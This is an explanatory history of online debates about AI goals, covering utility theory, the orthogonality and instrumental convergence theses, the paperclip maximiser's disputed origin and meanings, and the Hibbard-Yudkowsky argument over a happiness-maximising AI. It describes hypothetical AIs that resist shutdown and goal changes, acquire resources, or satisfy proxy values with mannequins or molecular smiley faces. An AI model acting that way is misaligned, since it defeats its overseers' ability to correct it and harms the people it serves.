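# Online debates over AI utility functions and how their arguments spread

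## Utility functions and the forums where they were debated

Since the early 2000s, people on mailing lists, blogs, forums and social media have argued about what goal an advanced artificial intelligence could safely have. Some feared that a machine much smarter than any human would pursue a badly chosen goal, with disastrous results for everyone. Others answered that such a machine would notice the mistake, or that "goal" is the wrong word for what happens inside a computer program. The participants included programmers, economists, philosophers and many people writing under pseudonyms. Arguments they first made by email later appeared in books, newspapers and the text AI companies use to train their systems.

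The debates took much of their vocabulary from economics and decision theory, the study of rational choice. The main term, "utility function", has an exact meaning in those fields.

### Scores, averages and maximisers

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent (anything that chooses between actions) can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the numbers of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

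EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Give the walker a light raincoat as a third option, and the scores might look like this:

| Action | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected score |
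|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 |
| Wear the raincoat | slightly damp: 4 | a little too warm: 7 | 2.4 + 2.8 = 5.2 |
| Take nothing | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0 + 4.0 = 4.0 |

A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever action it expects to score highest on its utility function. Its expectations can be wrong, and it need not have thought of every possible action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI theorist who appears in nearly all of these debates, makes this point in *Paperclip maximizer* about the best-known hypothetical maximiser, an AI that values only the number of paperclips. He says the definition requires only that, between two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the AI always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

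The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker scores being wet at 2, damp at 3, encumbered at 4, too warm at 5 and free at 8. The ranking is the same as before, but the expected scores are now 4.0 for the umbrella, 3.8 for the raincoat and 4.4 for taking nothing, so the maximiser takes nothing. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, would not change any decision. A designer who ranked every outcome correctly could therefore still give a machine the wrong goal by getting the gaps between the scores wrong.

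Newcomers to the debates tended to misunderstand the word "utility". LessWrong, the discussion site where many of these arguments ended up, has a reference page on *utility function* that lists confusions to avoid. Utility measures how strongly an agent pursues things such as chocolate ice cream; it is not another thing the agent pursues. It also differs from money. Most people would take a certain $1,000,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,010, although the gamble pays $5 more on average. If $0 is worth 0 to them, $1 million is worth 1 and $2 million is worth 1.2, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the certain million. Utility theory also has no special tie to utilitarianism, the moral philosophy, because a utility function can give its highest score to anything.

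A harder ambiguity in the term "utility function" runs through two decades of threads. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separated two senses of the term in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A utility function may be prescriptive, meaning that programmers wrote it into the AI, or descriptive, meaning that it summarises preferences the agent has for other reasons. The descriptive sense rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem applies to an agent that can compare any two gambles, whose preferences never run in a circle, that treats no outcome as infinitely good or bad, and whose preference between two gambles stays the same when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. Decision theorists still dispute whether that function corresponds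 to anything real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient bookkeeping device, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. A program could have a utility function in the descriptive sense even if an engineer could find no such function in its code.

A reward signal is a number that a learning system receives during training or operation and that reinforces whatever the system just did. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward signal changes the system, which may or may not come to care about the number.

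Alex Turner argued in a much-discussed 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function. Technical writers often ignore this distinction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, defines a "reward function" as a mapping from outcomes to real numbers, regardless of the actions taken, which is effectively a utility function. Readers of old threads have to check which of the two the writer meant, especially in discussions of wireheading, the practice of raising one's own reward signal directly.

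### Two theses about goals

Two claims about such agents come up so often that participants refer to them by name alone. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named both theses. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, along which possible minds can vary freely.

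Bostrom stated the first thesis with caveats that later quotations often drop. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis also concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, and he added that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

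Before the second thesis had a name, Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He gave a ten-minute version at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, includes the example that people remember, a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it could no longer play chess. Bostrom credited him but disliked the word "drive", pointing out that filing a tax return serves many human goals, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

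By 2012 people on the mailing lists had been arguing about AI goals for more than a decade, so early participants often defended or attacked one of these theses without a shared name for it, and sometimes didn't notice that there were two.

### From mailing lists to social media

The oldest venue was the Extropians list, an email list that the Extropy Institute started in 1991. The institute was a transhumanist group whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. AI was one of many subjects on the list, along with cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars, politics and morality. The archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Including the successor list, extropy-chat, brings the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years. Members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky,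 the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Wei Dai, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), in 2000. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, one early subscriber traces the name to Yudkowsky's complaint that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. The list was for the most shocking material, which soon meant AI.

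Neither list had votes, and each reply quoted the message it answered and went to every subscriber, so a poor argument took up as much of the inbox as a good one. The lists differed in how much their owners tolerated. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and gave advanced topics priority over going through the basics again. He had been blunter the year before in *Re: comparisons with other lists*, where Yudkowsky (2001) resolved to cut off arguments about racism and sexism at once on every list he moderated, since people could have them elsewhere. Such policies are ordinary for mailing lists, but the man who decided what was on topic on SL4 was also the most prominent participant in its arguments, which is relevant when reading the archive.

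Newcomers had an easier time in the list's chat room. According to the SL4 site, it had a dozen or more people in it at any hour and was "sometimes newbie-friendly".

Many of the same people took part in several lists. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Yudkowsky about two draft book chapters in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He addressed the message to SL4 and copied it to three more lists: extropy-chat, a list of the World Transhumanist Association, and a list on artificial general intelligence. Adding up the lists' memberships would therefore overstate how many people took part. Outsiders saw little of these discussions. They could read the web archives, but for years the site that held the old Extropians messages barred search engines from indexing them.

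Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer. Anyone with a browser could read it and comment. An early snapshot that Rice cites lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom and several academic economists and philosophers. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate on the blog about how suddenly AI might overtake humans.

LessWrong followed in February 2009, starting with Yudkowsky's old blog posts. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, he was frustrated with SL4 because he thought the people he argued with there could not reason well enough, and he set out to teach them. The site nested replies under the comments they answered and, like Reddit, let readers vote both up and down. For the first time in these debates, readers could collectively make an argument more or less visible. At its peak, between 2011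 and 2013, LessWrong drew more than 15,000 pageviews a day. In 2011, SL4 had about a thousandth of LessWrong's activity.

LessWrong declined after 2013, reached its low point in 2016 and 2017, and recovered on new software that opened for public testing in September 2017. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work on AI goals, opened in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly, so it has been more like a research seminar than an open forum.

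Meanwhile the arguments had spread to general platforms: Facebook (which opened in 2004), Reddit (2005), Twitter (2006, renamed X in 2023) and Hacker News (2007), a discussion site popular with programmers. All are far larger than LessWrong, but only a small fraction of their posts are about AI goals, so their total membership is a poor guide to the size of the debate. Reddit and Hacker News have nested replies and votes, and each Reddit community has its own volunteer moderators and tone. Readers of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog *Slate Star Codex* set up a Reddit community in February 2014, and in August 2015 critics set up another, r/SneerClub, to mock LessWrong and its offshoots. Facebook users choose who can see their posts, and old exchanges are hard to find again. Twitter favors short posts, and its users can share one sentence from a thread with thousands of people who never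 saw the rest.

### What the archives leave out

An unusual amount of text from these debates survives, with dates and names attached, but the record has gaps. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the public archive begins only in 1996. Another gap of about a year and a half separates that archive's last messages from the first in extropy-chat's. SL4's archive survives, but in a form that few people will read through. Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay someone to turn it into a single readable file. One volunteer joined the pages together and got a 128-megabyte document that crashed his browser. Most accounts of SL4, whether friendly or hostile, therefore rely on the few threads that people kept linking to.

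Votes on LessWrong are a weak measure of who won an argument. An upvote can mean that a comment changed the reader's mind, that it expressed well what the reader already thought, or that it was funny. Some votes had nothing to do with the argument, and a low score from 2014 to 2016 may reflect a grudge. Moderators banned one user in July 2014 for downvoting particular people en masse, and he apparently came back under another name that December. They banned another account for retributive downvoting a year later, and in December 2016 the site switched downvotes off for a time, according to Rice.

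Most readers never voted or wrote anything, so the archive doesn't record how a thread affected them unless they said so later. For example, one student might have read a thread in 2010, found it convincing and gone to work on AI because of it, while another might have found it absurd and stopped reading.

People who left are also missing from the record. Around 2013 many of LessWrong's core members stopped posting there, some moving to their own blogs and others to organisations that did most of their work offline. Critics left too, and occasionally deleted their posts. A Tumblr writer known as su3su2u1, who had criticised Yudkowsky and his research institute, admitted in February 2016 to using several other pseudonyms and lying about personal details under them, and soon afterwards deleted the account. A count of critics in the record can therefore be too high, where one person wrote under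 several names, or too low, where posts are gone. Agreement among the regulars who remained on LessWrong in 2016 is also poor evidence of what the people who had argued there in 2011 came to believe.

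## The paperclip example and its two meanings

Nobody knows for certain who invented the paperclip maximiser, the most famous example in the debates. Yudkowsky and Bostrom each wrote about it in 2003, a few months apart. They gave different accounts of how a machine could come to have the goal of making paperclips, and the difference affects how people should try to prevent it.

### Who mentioned paperclips first

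The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the prospect of hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. He did not present the example as a new idea or say how the AI would have acquired its goal.

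That summer, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) used paperclips as an example twice. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August. Internet Archive snapshots of his website include the paper on 5 August but not on 29 July. He cited Yudkowsky for an experiment suggesting that a confined AI could talk its way out, and for the idea that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness", but he cited nobody for the paperclips.

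Yudkowsky's message predates the conference by more than four months, but that doesn't settle where the example came from. Academics usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may already have been drafting his in March. Both men belonged to the Extropians list, and either could have heard the example from the other in an unrecorded conversation. They could also have thought of it independently, since a paperclip is a fairly obvious choice for something cheap, harmless and unimportant.

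Yudkowsky has tentatively claimed credit for the example. In 2018 the podcast host Sam Harris asked him whether it came from Bostrom. He answered, "As far as I know, it's me," and a moment later, "It could still be Bostrom." He explained that somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea probably began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". The exchange appears in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

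In February 2023 he offered $200, apparently never claimed, to anyone who could find his original message. He remembered writing about people losing control of an AI's utility function, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips turning out to be the most efficient way to satisfy it. The March 2003 message doesn't mention molecules, so either he wrote an earlier one or he misremembered the details.

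Much of this dating comes from a report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote for a LessWrong user, who posted it as a comment. The report's account of the conference and the limits of the evidence is sensible, but it has at least two faults. It includes Yudkowsky's first answer to Harris but not his second, and it dates the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, although the list's archive has one from 15 February 2004. In that discussion, Keith Henson, another subscriber, suggested that the machine might reconsider its goal, and Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Neither man explained the example, and Henson was replying to a message that already mentioned turning everything in sight into paperclips.

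The report's four-month error about 2004 matters mainly because the report also includes the finding that neither list mentions paperclips before March 2003. A search that missed a discussion in February 2004 could also have missed one in 2002. The safest conclusion is that Yudkowsky wrote the oldest mention found so far, and Bostrom wrote the oldest known account of how such a machine might come about.

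### A foolish goal, or a goal nobody chose

Bostrom used the example for two purposes. It first illustrated his point that artificial minds need not have human motives, one of the ways he said superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. He wrote that a superintelligence's sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggested that a "well-meaning team of programmers" could create such an AI by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The AI would then start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

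Most readers have taken the paperclip example as a story about people who choose a foolish goal. In today's terms, it is an outer alignment failure, in which the AI pursues the goal it was given but that goal was badly chosen. Bostrom's wording is slightly more ambiguous. The well-meaning programmers presumably did not want a universe full of paperclips, and he never wrote that they asked for one. But they design the goal themselves, and his warning about wishes makes sense only if the AI carries out the wish.

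Yudkowsky says he meant something else. He told Harris that the original discussion began when somebody argued that people should not stand in the way of minds smarter than themselves, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathised with the sentiment but thought it rested on a factual mistake. He worried about an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. In this version, nobody asks for paperclips. The makers try to give the AI a better goal, but the task proves too difficult technically, and the AI ends up with an arbitrary one.

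That is roughly what researchers now call an inner alignment failure, in which training leaves the AI with a goal other than the one its makers tried to give it. The term came into use only in 2019, so neither man could have used it in 2003. Yudkowsky's description is also broader, since it covers any loss of control over the AI's goals, including one caused by a programming error.

| | Foolish goal (outer alignment failure) | Unchosen goal (inner alignment failure) |
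|---|---|---|
| What the makers ask for | Paperclips, or something else that turns out badly when maximised | Something good |
| What the AI ends up wanting | What they asked for | Something else, worthless to people |
| Where the mistake lies | In choosing or wording the goal | In the process meant to instil the goal |
| What would help | A better goal, or an AI that works out what people meant | A training method that reliably instils the intended goal, and a way to check the result |

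A medical example clarifies the difference in remedies. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI to eliminate cancer and defines success as a world with no cancer. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* points out that an AI could meet that definition by vaporising every human being. The laboratory could avoid this outcome with a better definition.

Now suppose the definition is perfect and the laboratory trains the AI by rewarding good results on research problems. The AI might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied good results during training, such as a pattern in the laboratory's data. Once it was powerful enough to produce that pattern directly, it would have no reason to help patients. Rewriting the definition would not fix this, because the AI never adopted it as its goal.

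The remedies that Bostrom proposed in 2003 mostly address the first kind of failure. He wanted designers to give a superintelligence philanthropic values. They could also ask it to work out the real intention behind a request, which would reduce the danger from "infelicitous wording". And he recommended building it with an explicit, clearly identifiable top goal, because such an AI would have no rational reason to abandon a friendly goal. All this assumes that designers can give the machine a goal of their choice, which Yudkowsky saw as the unsolved part. An explicit top goal would make matters worse if it were the wrong one, since the AI would protect it just as firmly. Bostrom himself wrote that his paperclip maker would resist changes to its goal "with all its might".

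Yudkowsky also considers the foolish-goal story unrealistic. He told Harris that the first general AI will come out of a laboratory devoted to building one, for the same reason that the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He said the laboratory's staff would not be stupid enough to tell it to make paperclips, make money or end all war, which he dismissed as Hollywood plots. This argument works better against literal paperclips than against the general worry, because a laboratory could still give an AI a wrong goal that seemed wise to everyone involved. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of the example, one commenter thought that a serious mistake of this kind would more likely involve maximising "happiness" than any physical object.

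The two accounts agree on what happens after the AI has its goal. Yudkowsky asked Harris's listeners to imagine a powerful being from another dimension that offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would find effective ways to make enormous numbers of them. They would still grow food, do scientific research and defend themselves, because all of that would help them keep making paperclips. He argued that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent. People who use the example only to explain the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence can therefore leave out where the goal came from, and many do.

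This makes it easy to slip from one account into the other. Soon after Yudkowsky complained about the factory story, Harris illustrated the danger with an AI that people had told to cure Alzheimer's disease and that would not let them switch it off. This AI was pursuing the goal its makers had given it. Yudkowsky replied that they were "still on the same map" and that he agreed with most of it.

It is harder to say how far to trust Yudkowsky's account of his original intention. The March 2003 message fits his memory of the argument in one respect, since he seems to have been answering somebody who expected good things of future AIs. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal learning agent, as an example of a system that would be "unalterably hostile". In that case, at least, he was worried more about the AI's design than about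 a silly request. But in February 2004 he told SL4 that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which reads more like advice about choosing goals. His later account may well be right, but no known text from 2003 confirms it.

### The squiggle maximizer

Yudkowsky kept correcting the popular version. In December 2018 he wrote on Twitter that the original idea concerned an "utter alignment failure", after which the AI's utility function would seem random to humans. In October 2022, also on Twitter, he called the usual interpretation a misunderstanding and its lesson "false and not valuable".

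A LessWrong user who had read that exchange asked in January 2023 how the example could be wrong when Bostrom's book and popular introductions to AI risk all used it. One commenter defended a version of the usual lesson, that people have to be extraordinarily precise if an AI will do exactly what they tell it. Another asked why Yudkowsky had let almost everyone misread his best-known metaphor for a decade before complaining. He had complained to Harris nearly five years earlier, but that was still about fifteen years after the first known mention of the example.

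LessWrong's editors had changed the site's entry on the paperclip maximiser by April 2023. The old version opened with a line from Yudkowsky about an AI that neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, though it cited Bostrom's 2003 paper as the first description of a paperclip maximiser. The edit history on the Alignment Forum shows that Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, replaced "Paperclip" with "Squiggle" in the definition, so that the AI now valued "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". He attributed the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003 and added a historical note stating as fact that the original lesson had been inner alignment failure.

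In his next edit, Arnold credited the first mention to Yudkowsky alone. He also changed the note to read that Yudkowsky "has since stated" what the lesson was, which is as much as the evidence supports.

A squiggle, in this usage, is a tiny shape with no value to anyone. Yudkowsky expects the shapes to be small because an AI could then make more of them. If an AI scores one point for every object of a certain kind and has a fixed mass of material, halving the mass of each object doubles its score. It would therefore shrink the objects until they barely counted as the right kind of thing.

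Yudkowsky doesn't think his argument depends on the squiggles being tiny, however. Giant mechanical clocks would work equally well, as long as even someone very open-minded about what is valuable would find no value in them. When another user asked how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence was to want mainly tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four. He admitted he had never considered the question before that day and could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

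Several readers objected to the new name. One accepted that it might help spread awareness of squiggle maximisers but thought it made no sense otherwise, because the two ideas have different meanings and implications and their shared origin is "just etymology". Another agreed that nobody expects exactly the paperclip story to happen, but considered it a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject and had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else. A third complained that the editors had moved existing posts to the new label and in effect deleted the paperclip maximiser as people actually understood it.

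The objectors have the stronger case. Neither of the 2003 texts mentions a squiggle or a failed attempt to train a good goal into a machine. The new name also ties a general warning to one guess about what the AI would want, and Yudkowsky himself gives that guess about a one in four chance of being right. Newcomers can learn from the historical note that the example has two meanings, but the note could have appeared under the old title.

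In April 2026 the entry was still called "Squiggle Maximizer (formerly 'Paperclip maximizer')" and had last been edited on 5 April 2023. It was only partly rewritten. The definition is about squiggles, but the AI in the description goes on to accumulate paperclips, and the entry still uses Bostrom's words to describe Earth and space turning into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

LessWrong has a second entry, still called "Paperclip maximizer", edited by Yudkowsky and others and last updated in October 2025. It defines the AI's utility more exactly, as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand paperclips that last a year are therefore worth the same as one that lasts a thousand years. This definition fits either account of where the goal came from.

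### Factories, newspapers and a game

Outside the forums, some early retellings credited Yudkowsky. LessWrong users collected links to them, and a July 2011 post noted that the novelist behind *Robopocalypse* had cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people and changed whom they credited.

The book also describes an AI that manages production in a factory and is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. This is the plainest form of the foolish-goal reading, and it closely resembles the version that Yudkowsky, speaking to Harris, said had "got a little bit distorted in being whispered on". Bostrom, who also has a claim to the example, told it this way in a widely read book, so the distortion, if it was one, did not come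 only from careless retelling. But Bostrom did not confine himself to foolish goals. In a later interview he called the paperclip example a stand-in for a wider category of failures, and described the underlying problem as making AI an extension of human will rather than letting some "random, unforeseen and unwanted objective" shape its behaviour.

Newspapers shortened the story and sometimes left out the AI's makers. *The Economist* retold it in June 2016 under the heading "Frankenstein's paperclips"; Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* is a copy of the article. The writer credited Bostrom and asked readers to imagine an AI which "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". In this version the AI seems to choose its own goal, rather than being given a bad one or acquiring one through faulty training. A reader could easily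 conclude that the danger is a machine acting on a sudden whim, which neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had argued. The article did keep the point of Bostrom's first passage, that AIs need not have humanlike motives.

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts by making paperclips one click at a time, then buys wire and machines, and eventually uses up the universe. The game follows the factory version of the example, since the goal is fixed from the start and the early stages involve running a paperclip business. It teaches instrumental convergence well, because money, computing power and human trust all help the player make more paperclips.

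The following month, Rhizome, a digital art organisation, published *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay that traced the game to Bostrom's book. The essayist did not admire the book and called Bostrom the "court philosopher" of the AI company DeepMind and of billionaires such as Elon Musk. Yudkowsky thought the game "lovely" but mentioned it to Harris as part of the distorted version. LessWrong now lists links to the game and to the *Economist* article under the heading "Squiggle Maximizer", although neither is about squiggles.

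The foolish-goal reading is still in use. In *Let's make paperclips!*, a recent, undated blog post, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, introduces the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence". In his scenario, people give a capable AI one objective, and it may then gather resources and resist being switched off without hating anyone or consciously seeking power. He then suggests that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Yudkowsky's version excludes that possibility. He told Harris that paperclips stand for something worthless however broadly one defines value, and that a paperclip still seems pointless no matter how long you stare at it.

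## Can a machine be taught to value human happiness? Hibbard against Yudkowsky

If an AI designed to make paperclips would be a disaster, an obvious alternative is one designed to make people happy. Bill Hibbard, a Wisconsin computer scientist, proposed such an AI in 2001 and described how engineers might build it. Yudkowsky replied that it would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The two argued about it on SL4 between 2002 and 2006, and in 2022 LessWrong users were still disputing what Hibbard had meant.

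### Emotions instead of laws

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and much more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He did not think that laws could make them safe. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, but laws are ambiguous and need interpreting, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant the basic values that encourage a learner to repeat some behaviours and avoid others. These values include eating and avoiding pain in animals, and would amount to unconditional love for all humans in the machine.

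Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its innate values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and would value those predictions too. Strictly speaking, this is a reward signal rather than a utility function, but both men mostly argued as if happiness were a score for the AI to maximise.

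Hibbard foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he modelled his on a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it. A machine that wanted our company might force itself on us. He thought a machine should have no values in its own interest, because people would understand its thoughts too poorly to resolve any conflict between its interests and theirs.

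The plan is attractive because it doesn't require a definition of happiness, which philosophers have never agreed on. Most people don't need a definition to tell when a friend is miserable, and a machine could learn from the same evidence.

Hibbard also wanted a standard that a government could enforce. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he attacked the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for relying on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly. He feared that wealthy organisations would define these words to suit themselves.

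### Mannequins, drugs and a baby's mother

The argument on SL4 had started by December 2002, when Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to be safe and benevolent, would not have positive and negative reinforcement in Hibbard's sense. On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected more concretely that an AI that valued happy expressions could satisfy itself with "euphoride", apparently an imaginary bliss drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would seem to work well until it could physically replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight. He added that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal".

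Hibbard answered the next day that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence". He thought Yudkowsky had described a machine that only reacts to what is in front of it, whereas an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family, friends, freedom, exercise and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction.

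Hibbard compared the AI to a baby, which at first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles. As the baby learns more about her, these values become connected to a much richer set. Hibbard said he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider "giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

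This is a good description of how people come to love each other, but a better model of the world improves an agent's predictions without necessarily changing what it wants. An AI that ultimately wants happy expressions may learn that freedom and friendship produce many of them and that mannequins would produce more. Hibbard needed the AI's values to grow richer as it learned, as a child's do, but he gave no reason to expect this in every intelligent learner. Yudkowsky also hadn't shown that it couldn't happen in a machine.

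### "The AI is the code"

Three years later Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, because he wanted a published example rather than an email. In the draft, molecular smiley faces replaced the mannequins. Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky on 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by them. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected more sharply that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

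Yudkowsky replied that "the AI *is* the code". Nobody hands it the code to look over and give back if the code does the wrong thing, and no separate mind checks the recogniser's verdicts against what the programmers wanted. If the recogniser scores tiny molecular faces highly, then making them is the AI's goal, and calling this stupid only judges it by somebody else's goal. He also argued that the mistake wouldn't show up in time. A young AI can't make molecular faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, their sheer number outweighs the programmers' "frantic frowns".

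Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky chose friendliness and distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one: discriminating between pictures, which only requires noticing that they differ and which any computer can do, and classifying them, which requires deciding which ones count as smiles. Suppose an AI's training examples include pictures of three human smiles, labelled positive, and some dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. It is later shown pictures of galaxies, tiny factories, more human smiles and some smiley faces. It could count the smiley faces as smiles or leave them out, and either choice would fit every training example. More computing power would not help, because the new pictures contain no information about which choice the programmers would prefer.

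An AI could know that a molecular face is not a person and still value it highly, just as a person can know that a film is fiction and still cry at it. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that an AI trained in Hibbard's way would have such values.

Hibbard had also changed his position and no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that one set of learning processes should keep updating a model of humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another learned how to act. In his last message to Yudkowsky he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, would learn the human consensus that a molecular smiley face is not human. Yudkowsky saw the same problem with rewarding agreement, since such an AI might be content with tiny speakers chirping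 "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to direct any attack at a stronger version of the plan. In this version, the AI recognises emotions as well as any human and keeps relearning how. It treats death as the worst possible unhappiness, so it has no motive to kill miserable people. It averages happiness instead of adding it up, gives extra weight to unhappiness, and has detailed models of every person and of how people affect one another. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He dismissed it too quickly, because several of the conditions each rule out a specific disaster. He was nearly as hard on himself, saying he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, that he still considered correct.

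Yudkowsky kept the smiley faces in the published chapter. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, reproduces the passage, in which he wrote only that the AI "may be able to" satisfy its values by tiling the galaxy with them, though he left out the "may" on his blog.

### The army's tanks

Yudkowsky supported the objection in his draft with a story about the US Army, which he told at greater length in 2008. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

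The story is undocumented. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, collects dozens of versions that differ on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the photos differed in clouds, shadows or film development. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spread the story widely in the early 1990s. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace it, found that Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a paper but told it in nearly the same words elsewhere. According to Gwern, he left out the warning there.

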